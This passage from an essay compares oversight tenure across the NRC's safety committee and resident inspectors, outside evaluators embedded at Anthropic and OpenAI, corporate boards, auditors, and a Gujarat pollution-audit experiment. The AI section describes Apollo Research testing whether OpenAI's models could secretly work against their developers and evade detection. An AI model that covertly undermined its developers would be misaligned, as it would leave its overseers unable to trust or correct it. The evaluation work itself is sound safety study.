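The NRC's commissioners appoint the members of its reactor safeguards committee. The committee reports directly to the commissioners and is independent of the agency's staff, whose safety reviews it checks, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Members serve four-year terms, normally no more than three, according to the NRC's *ACRS Membership*, so a member whom the commissioners reappoint twice can serve 12 years.

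Many members come from the industry. The ten listed in August 2025 included a former chief executive of the company that runs the Wolf Creek nuclear plant, and people from national laboratories, universities and the Navy's reactor programme. In its 2026 call for candidates, the NRC accepted that applicants might have financial interests in the industry, subject to its conflict-of-interest rules, and asked for a balance of viewpoints.

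Emche and colleagues interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former members, commissioners and NRC staff. Three of the five authors worked for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants new reactors licensed more efficiently. The team recommended a committee of about ten people, narrower reviews and adherence to term limits. They also wanted to stop any one member from dominating a subject, which becomes easier for someone who has been the committee's only specialist in it for a decade.

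Other proposals would give the appointer more influence. One report calls for commissioners to take a larger part in choosing members and the chair, and to look for people who are independent but also "collaborative and collegial". It also asks the agency not to let members "criticize, badger, or undermine" NRC staff who can't answer a question immediately, which suggests that some members had been hard on staff. Courtesy doesn't hinder the committee's work, but commissioners who select for it may also exclude people who persist with their questions.

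### Cutting the committee to its legal minimum

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. The committee's licensing reviews were to focus on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues, according to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

The order couldn't abolish the committee, because Congress had written it into law. The NRC now treats reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards as the committee's legal minimum, and the commissioners may refer other work to it. In 2023 the committee's stated purposes also included starting its own reviews of general safety problems. If it can examine such problems only when the commissioners ask, it loses much of its ability to raise questions the agency would rather avoid.

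Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety expert at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that the order would force the committee to shed members when it had only recently added members and expertise to deal with new reactor designs (Government Executive, 2025). Supporters of narrower reviews can reply that part-time experts should not spend their few meetings on familiar designs, which would justify changing the agenda but not having fewer people to examine novel designs.

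By April 2026 the committee had nine members, although the law allows 15. Bailey (2026), who runs the committee's office, warned the commissioners in *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* that three terms would end in mid-2027. One belonged to the only member whose main expertise was advanced reactor fuels and related materials, who did not want another term. Bailey expected the NRC's work on new reactors to increase and asked to start looking for a successor early, since an appointment can take a year.

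A long search leaves more seats vacant when members serve briefly. Suppose the NRC started each search only after a member had left, and each search took a year. If members served 12 years, each seat would be empty for one year in 13, and a nine-seat committee would average about 0.7 vacancies. If they served four years, each seat would be empty for one year in five, and the committee would average 1.8 vacancies. Bailey's approach avoids the gap, as long as the commissioners approve the search promptly.

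The average also doesn't show how much one departure can matter. If a nine-member committee loses its only fuel specialist, it still has eight members but may have to rely on the applicant and the agency's staff for the part of a new design that most needs checking. It can hire consultants, though they don't vote.

The commissioners have also become less secure. Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a cause, and after *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the others in the same way. The committee may be independent of the NRC's staff, but its members depend on the commissioners for reappointment, and the commissioners can lose their own jobs if they displease a president. Trump wants the agency to license reactors faster.

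### From seven years at one plant to ten

The NRC also keeps two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear plant. They are agency employees, not outside board members, but they are outsiders at the plant. They live nearby, walk through the plant every day and see the same managers for years. Familiarity should weaken an overseer's judgement most under these conditions.

From 1997 until September 2025, the NRC allowed an inspector to spend no more than seven years at one plant. The limit was meant to ensure that inspectors carried out the NRC's programmes impartially, according to the agency's internal watchdog (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2025).

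In 2024 the NRC weakened the rule by introducing a more flexible procedure that allowed exceptions, some of them for efficiency, while another of its manuals still set a strict limit. The inspector general found that the conflicting guidance could damage trust in the agency and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by deleting the strict limit and keeping the flexible procedure.

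The commissioners then raised the limit to ten years, citing "continued difficulty" in filling the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*). Commissioner Hanson had supported the change in one of his last votes because the old limit forced inspectors to move house at least every seven years (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*).

If every inspector stays until the limit, raising it from seven years to ten cuts forced moves by nearly a third, from about 14% of inspectors a year to 10%. Each plant also keeps more experience when an inspector leaves. With two inspectors and evenly spaced tours, the one who remains has been there for five years under the ten-year rule, compared with three and a half under the seven-year rule.

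Staffing was a real but limited problem. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing, according to *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026). This was an improvement on previous years, and most of that improvement must have come before the new limit could have had much effect.

There is less evidence about objectivity. NRC staff told the commissioners there were enough safeguards to detect an inspector who had become too close to a plant. But neither Safford's order nor Hanson's comments indicate whether inspectors find fewer problems, or treat them more leniently, after seven years. The order requires the staff to assess how the changes affect recruitment and retention, but it doesn't require them to assess leniency.

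As a safeguard, resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities must spend at least a week a year inspecting another site, and a new inspector normally overlaps with the old one for about three months, according to the NRC (2026). For reactors, the agency measures inspectors' objectivity by their "diverse experience". The measure got the worst rating, red, in 2025, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown late that year and expects to be temporary.

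Visits by regional inspectors are another safeguard, because people who don't know the plant's managers may question what a resident has come to accept. In its 2026 overhaul of inspections, the NRC plans to make some of these team visits smaller and less frequent while residents do more targeted work. The NRC will therefore rely more on residents while also allowing them to stay longer.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

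On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, while nonprofits under discussion for pilot projects would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture had also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

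Accenture is large enough to survive easily without Anthropic's fees, which may make it bolder than a small firm. But their joint business gives it a reason to want Anthropic's products to sell, and a bad report could hurt those sales.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had moved into its offices. They have desks, company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, adds that METR keeps the team's work confidential from its other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on separate projects. Anthropic generally doesn't share the design of its models with the team because METR's people may also work for other companies.

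OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. They will test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
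3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The company could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Goodfire will study the models' internal workings. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. Altman had endorsed access like an employee's, but OpenAI offers the assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

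### What the evaluators may publish

The evaluators' freedom to publish varies widely, even within Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of outside access, with METR alone at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest.

| Evaluator | Can it publish without permission? | What the company can withhold or remove |
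|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Middle level at Anthropic | Yes | Evaluators see less than METR does |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No | Anthropic can refuse publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, after any redactions | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |

METR can tell the public if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much, though it can't reveal what the company removed. Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions weaken its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

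Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but a reader would then know only that some information is missing.

The evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals, frightened employees will tell evaluators less, however much the evaluators are allowed to publish.

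### Will the evaluators rotate?

Neither company has announced a rule to rotate evaluators after a set time. Apollo's four-month assignment limits how familiar its team can become with OpenAI, but it is only a little longer than the handover the NRC allows when one inspector replaces another at a fuel facility. In those four months, the team will have to learn how OpenAI works, carry out its tests and leave. If Apollo wants a second assignment, it will need OpenAI's agreement within months of delivering its first findings.

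METR's team at Anthropic has the opposite problem if it stays for years. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues, which should help METR learn more but may also make it harder for the evaluators to judge those employees severely.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people will struggle just to read everything Anthropic produces.

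Rotation would be difficult with so few qualified people. The NRC has a national workforce of inspectors and still found a seven-year limit hard to maintain. METR must already staff teams for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Working for both makes it less dependent on either company, but a flaw in its methods could lead it to overlook the same kind of danger at both.

Nuclear inspectors also have a legal right to be at the plant. American regulations require the plant's owner to give them office space and immediate access, and the owner can't replace an inspector who finds too many problems. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators voluntarily, and either company could stop inviting them.

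## Company directors and auditors

Thousands of listed companies have outside directors and publish who sits on their boards and when each person joined. Researchers can therefore compare tenure across these boards, which they can't do with a single rate-setting committee or safety panel.

Outside directors mainly watch managers on behalf of shareholders, so these studies measure their performance by the company's value, the chief executive's pay and errors in the accounts. A board could do well on all three measures while ignoring dangers to the public.

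### The nine-year test

Under Britain's corporate governance code, more than nine years on a board counts as a sign that an outside director may no longer be independent. The company can still call her independent if it explains why. Under a separate provision, the chair should normally leave after nine years.

The Financial Reporting Council's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024*, the latest edition, applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025. A company that departs from it must explain why and give a date by which it will comply. For example, Uniphar's *Corporate Governance Statement* reports that the company's chair has served more than nine years and will step down at the 2026 annual meeting.

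Other countries set different limits. Most of those in the table come from Huang and Hilary's survey in *Zombie board* (2018), and the South Korean limit comes from ISS-Corporate's *Experience or independence*.

| Where | Limit for an outside director | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 years | She reaches the regulatory maximum |
| United Kingdom | 9 years | The company must explain why she is still independent |
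| Hong Kong | 9 years | Shareholders can vote to keep her |
| France | 12 years | She no longer counts as independent |
| European Commission's recommendation | 12 years, or three terms | She should leave |
| United States | No general limit | Some investors object |

Australia considered a nine-year guideline and dropped it. Brookings' *The trend towards board term limits is based on faulty logic* argues that term limits threaten companies' performance. The longest limit in the table is twice the shortest, so regulators disagree about when familiarity becomes a problem.

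### A peak at around ten years

Huang and Hilary looked for the best average tenure of outside directors in 12,846 yearly records from 2,222 large and medium-sized American companies between 1998 and 2010. They compared the average time each board's outside directors had served with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets.

They allowed the relationship to curve:

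Q = a + bT − cT² + other influences

If b and c are both positive, Q rises with average tenure (T) until T = b/2c and then falls. The researchers controlled for 23 other influences, such as company size and the chief executive's age. They also compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies could not produce the result.

Q peaked at an average tenure of about ten years and was fairly flat between eight and eleven. The effect was modest. As average tenure rose from five years to seven, predicted Q rose from 1.697 to 1.720, an increase of about 1.3%, or $13 million for a company worth $1 billion.

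The harm from short tenure appeared only in companies that outsiders found hard to understand, such as those few stock analysts followed. Long tenure generally did more damage where the chief executive had founded the company, chaired the board or served for many years. Both findings fit the explanation that directors gain knowledge but lose independence as they serve, since knowledge matters most in a complicated company and independence matters most under a powerful chief executive.

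But a company's performance might also affect its directors' tenure. A struggling company may find it hard to recruit new directors, so the old ones stay. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at 151 outside directors who died suddenly, mostly from causes unrelated to the company. Over three days, the share price rose by 1.0% relative to the market when a death moved average tenure towards ten years, and fell by 1.4% when a death moved it away from ten.

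This is good evidence that poor performance doesn't explain the whole pattern, but weaker evidence about the effect of average tenure itself. A death moves the average away from ten years when a board with a low average loses a veteran or one with a high average loses a newcomer, and investors may have valued that particular person.

The result also gives little support to a nine-year limit. If every director leaves after L years and departures are evenly spaced, average tenure is L/2, so a nine-year limit gives an average of 4.5 years, far below the estimated peak. A board would need a limit of about 20 years to average ten.

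### The case for directors who stay

Dou, Sahgal and Zhang (2015), in *Should Independent Directors Have Term Limits?*, viewed long service more favourably. They also studied large and medium-sized American companies, but counted the outside directors who had served for at least 15 years.

These veteran directors attended more meetings and sat on more committees. Companies with more of them paid chief executives less and were more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. These companies also made fewer but better acquisitions.

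According to UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of holding on to your board members*, an account from the researchers' university, one more veteran director on the committee that sets pay was associated with 3.2% lower pay for the chief executive. Companies with one veteran on the audit committee, which checks the accounts, were about 25% less likely to misreport deliberately than companies with none there.

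Dou suggested that a director's reputation becomes tied to a company over 15 years, so she would lose more if it failed. A long-serving director also depends less on managers for information, because she remembers earlier decisions and can compare them with what she hears now.

These findings are compatible with Huang and Hilary's. Suppose seven outside directors have served for 18, 16, 12, 9, 7, 5 and 3 years. Their average tenure is ten years, which is the estimated peak, and two of them are veterans by Dou's definition. If the company replaced everyone who had served more than nine years with new directors, it would lose both veterans and one other director, and the average would fall to 3.4 years.

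Outside the published work, the researchers said they thought the best tenure for a director was 21 years. If every director left after 21 years, average tenure would be 10.5 years, very close to Huang and Hilary's peak. The match may be a coincidence, since the 21-year figure was not one of the study's findings.

### How selection could produce either result

A director who has served 15 years differs from a new one in more than experience, because neither she nor the company has ended the relationship in that time. If directors who leave earlier differ from those who stay, long service can look good or bad even if it has no effect on the directors themselves.

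Suppose 100 people join company boards, and half of them are good at challenging managers. Each year 5% of the good directors and 15% of the weak ones leave, perhaps because shareholders notice the difference. After 15 years about 23 good directors and four weak ones remain, so 84% of the veterans are good, compared with half of the newcomers. A researcher would find that veterans are better at challenging managers, even though no director improved over time.

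Now suppose that chief executives get rid of directors who challenge them, so 15% of the good directors leave each year but only 5% of the weak ones. Weak directors then make up 84% of the veterans. The researcher would conclude that long service makes directors worse, although no director has become worse.

Both kinds of selection probably occur on real boards. *On Long-Tenured Independent Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) reports that companies disproportionately choose long-serving directors as lead independent director, the outsider who speaks for the others. This may be because long service makes directors more useful, or because companies keep their most useful directors.

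Age also makes the comparison harder. Masulis, Wang and colleagues found in *Directors older and wiser or too old to govern* that older independent directors attended meetings less reliably and were less likely to sit on important committees. If a study finds that long-serving directors do less, the cause might therefore be their age rather than their long service. Dou and colleagues found that long-serving directors did more, which this effect of age can't explain.

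Forced departures would give better evidence because they remove good and weak directors alike. The sudden deaths are the closest example, but there were only 151, and they show how investors reacted rather than how well the remaining directors did their jobs.

### Mixing veterans and newcomers

Average tenure doesn't show how tenure is spread across a board. Five directors who all joined ten years ago can have the same average as five who joined at different times over the past 20 years. The directors who joined together may have become close, while the mixed board will usually include both directors who served during the last crisis and directors who joined after it.

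Li and Wahid (2018), in *Director tenure diversity and board monitoring effectiveness*, tested whether boards with more varied director tenure monitor more effectively, using 13,903 yearly records from 1,966 American companies between 2000 and 2012. Their main measure was the standard deviation of directors' tenure divided by its average. It is zero if all directors joined on the same day and rises as tenure becomes more varied.

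Mixed boards were more likely to dismiss the chief executive after the share price did badly. The dismissals didn't seem rash, since these companies were also more likely to gain value in the year after a new chief executive arrived. Companies with mixed pay committees were less likely to overpay.

Audit committees whose members had served for different lengths of time were linked to fewer restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. If members leave at evenly spaced times, Li and Wahid's measure of variety in tenure is about 0.58, however long each member serves. Their main estimate implies that such a committee would have about 11% lower odds of a restatement over three years than one whose members had all joined together, but the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. A second measure of variety showed no clear effect in the same test, though it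 did when they compared each company with itself over time.

Average tenure had no detectable link with whether a board dismissed a failing chief executive. Li and Wahid therefore warn that term limits could shorten service without making tenure more varied. In the arithmetic above, cutting everyone's service from 18 years to nine on an evenly staggered board leaves the variety at 0.58. A limit would help a board whose members had all stayed for decades, as long as they didn't all leave at once.

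A well-run company might have both a mixed board and strict oversight without either causing the other. To address this, Li and Wahid used local living costs and the amount of water near a company's headquarters to predict the supply of possible directors. They reasoned that expensive areas have fewer candidates and that cities on the water are easier to reach. The results held up, but port cities may differ from inland ones in many other ways. Li and Wahid leave readers to decide whether the mixture caused the better oversight.

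They also found very little evidence that mixed boards made companies more profitable, and no evidence that such boards raised later share returns. Directors who are good at catching mistakes may not be especially good at giving business advice, or their strictness may have drawbacks that cancel the benefits.

In *The role of the board in moderating the relationship between board diversity* (2026), Sabsombat, Smith and Tang still called the findings on board diversity and the quality of company accounts inconclusive. They attributed much of the uncertainty to studies that focus on visible traits such as gender and age and overlook education, tenure and experience.

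### Who joined before the chief executive

A director can have no job, contract or family tie at a company and still owe her seat to the person she oversees. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured this with a simple fraction, which they call co-option:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive ÷ all directors

At about 1,500 American companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% had joined after the chief executive took office. Only about a third of the directors on a typical board were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office.

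The researchers then compared companies whose co-option differed by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a ten-member board:

| What they measured | With about three more co-opted directors out of ten |
|---|---|
| How strongly poor share returns raise the risk of dismissal | About two-thirds weaker |
| The chief executive's pay | 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year |
| Spending on buildings, equipment and similar assets | 3% higher, relative to the average |

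The share of independent directors, the usual measure of independence, explained far less. It had no significant effect on whether poor returns led to the chief executive's dismissal, and it wasn't associated with lower pay. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive monitored him more strictly than those who had joined after him, who behaved much like other co-opted directors.

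Part of this has an innocent explanation. A good chief executive stays longer, so more directors join during his time, and the board has less reason to dismiss him. Coles and colleagues controlled for the chief executive's time in office and got mostly the same results, though the link with dismissal lost statistical significance in one of the stricter versions of the analysis. They also counted any chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, which must include some who left for a better job.

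A change in stock exchange rules allowed a better test. From 2002 the main American exchanges required most directors of a listed company to be independent. Companies that fell short usually added new directors, all of whom joined after the current chief executive. For example, a nine-member board with four independent directors could comply by adding two more, making six of 11 independent. If the original nine had all joined before the chief executive, co-option (the share of directors who joined after the chief executive) would rise from zero to 18%. The results from these companies were broadly consistent with the other results.

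Term limits can raise co-option in the same way, because they remove the directors who hired the chief executive. If directors serve for T years and leave at evenly spaced times, a fraction s/T of the board will have joined during a chief executive's first s years in office, and the whole board will have joined after T years.

| Chief executive's years in office | Co-opted if directors serve 9 years | Co-opted if directors serve 15 years | Co-opted if directors serve 20 years |
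|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 20% | 15% |
| 6 | 67% | 40% | 30% |
| 9 | 100% | 60% | 45% |

Dou and colleagues found that veteran directors were tougher on pay and dismissal. Experience might have helped them, but they may also have been tougher because they didn't owe their seats to the chief executive. Chief executives in the sample had served for about eight years on average, so most directors with 15 years' service must have joined before them.

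How much this should worry a company depends on who chooses the new directors. After 2002, stock exchanges reduced the chief executive's direct role in nominating directors, but Coles and colleagues think he usually kept some influence. If he had none, we could infer little about a director's loyalty to him from when she joined.

### The dispute over staggered boards

Many American companies stagger their boards by electing only a third of the directors each year, as Anthropic plans to do once most of its founders have left. This protects boards from hostile buyers and angry shareholders, and economists have argued for two decades about whether it is good for companies.

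Bebchuk and Cohen (2005), in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards*, found that companies with staggered boards had a lower Tobin's Q. The link was stronger when the staggered board was set up in the company's charter, which shareholders can't change by themselves, than when it was set up in the bylaws, which they can. This pattern would be expected if protecting directors from removal reduced a company's value. They described their evidence on cause and effect as suggestive.

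Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) disagreed in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited*. They studied what happened over several decades when companies adopted or dropped a staggered board, and found no evidence that staggering reduced value. Staggering was associated with higher value in companies that did a lot of research or relied heavily on the commitment of partners such as suppliers and employees.

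Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides make different comparisons. Bebchuk and Cohen mainly compared companies that had staggered boards to companies that didn't. If low-value companies are more likely to want takeover protection, staggered boards will look harmful in this comparison even if they have no effect. Following the same company before and after a change avoids this problem, but companies rarely change their boards without other things changing too.

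In their study of tenure, Huang and Hilary found that staggered boards were associated with higher company value. They attributed the difference from Bebchuk and Cohen's result to data from after 2002 and to comparing each company with itself over time.

On balance, the newer evidence makes it hard to claim that staggered terms harm companies in general. They might help some companies and hurt others because they protect directors from shareholders, whereas at the Federal Reserve they are meant to protect members from a president. That protection is useful when shareholders want quick profits from a project that needs ten years. But shareholders may be the only people who can remove a failing chief executive whom the directors are shielding, and staggered terms slow them down.

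Staggered terms also don't protect directors from the chief executive. A chief executive who influences which directors the company renominates can still replace a third of them each year. A staggered board may therefore be secure against outsiders while becoming more loyal to the chief executive it oversees.

### Replacing the auditor

An auditor is an outside accounting firm that checks a company's accounts. It faces a stronger conflict of interest than most directors because the company it checks also pays it and may not hire it again.

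An auditor's length of service matters in much the same way as a director's. Huang and Hilary cite several newer studies that found audit quality improved in the early years and then declined, while older ones found long service either consistently good or consistently bad. These studies have the same selection problem as those of directors, because a company can choose to keep an easygoing auditor.

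Compulsory rotation takes away part of that choice. EU law generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, though countries can allow up to 20 if the company puts the contract out to tender. American law lets the firm stay but requires the lead partner, who is in charge of the audit, to change after five years.

In the 1970s, Italy began requiring companies to change audit firms after at most nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the results in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* New auditors charged 16% less than expected in their first year, although they worked about 17% more hours. They later raised their fees. The quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

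Those three years of weaker checking are a third of a nine-year appointment. The low first-year fee is also a problem for a policy meant to increase independence, because an auditor who starts at a discount needs to keep the client long enough to recover it.

Replacing only the audit partner may work better than replacing the whole firm. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese records of the corrections that auditors required before a company published its accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

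The new partner may have noticed things the departing partner had come to accept. The departing partner probably took extra care because she knew a colleague would soon go through her work and didn't want to be caught in a mistake. Rotation can therefore improve checking before anyone is replaced, provided the successor is competent and will actually review the work.

These studies don't prove that changing the partner is better than changing the firm, because China and Italy differ in many ways. But a new firm has to learn much more from the company itself than a new partner does, since the partner inherits her firm's files and can ask her colleagues about the client. The company still pays its auditor under either rule.

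### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an outside pollution audit every year, but let each factory choose and pay its own auditor. An experiment there changed who chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the experiment for two years with the state's environmental regulator. It covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system and made several changes for the rest:

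1. **Random assignment.** The researchers gave each factory an auditor at random, so an auditor couldn't win business by being lenient.
2. **Central payment.** A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, whatever they reported.
3. **Repeat checks.** Other technicians visited some factories soon after the auditor, without warning him which ones, and measured the same pollutants again.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

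The old auditing system had largely failed. Auditors typically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. According to Duflo and colleagues, they reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. The factories then reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a median factory to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest report.

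This is much stronger evidence than the studies of directors. Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so neither factory quality nor managers' preferences can explain the difference. The researchers also measured pollution themselves, so they could tell whether auditors had become more truthful or just harsher.

Random assignment and central payment reduced p in the expected loss pR, because a factory could no longer drop an auditor for an unwelcome report. Auditors therefore had little to gain from altering a reading to please a client, and repeat checks meant they might be caught if they did.

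But the experiment tested these changes as a package, so the main comparison can't show whether central payment would have worked without repeat checks, or whether the checks alone would have been enough. The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, which helps a little in separating its effect from the rest, but auditors and factories also had more experience of the system by then.

Repeat checks also need something that a second person can measure. A technician can return to a chimney a few weeks later and take another reading, but a director's judgement that a chief executive deserves more time is much harder to check. Copying only the random assignment and central payment would leave out the repeat checks, which may have been an essential part of the package.
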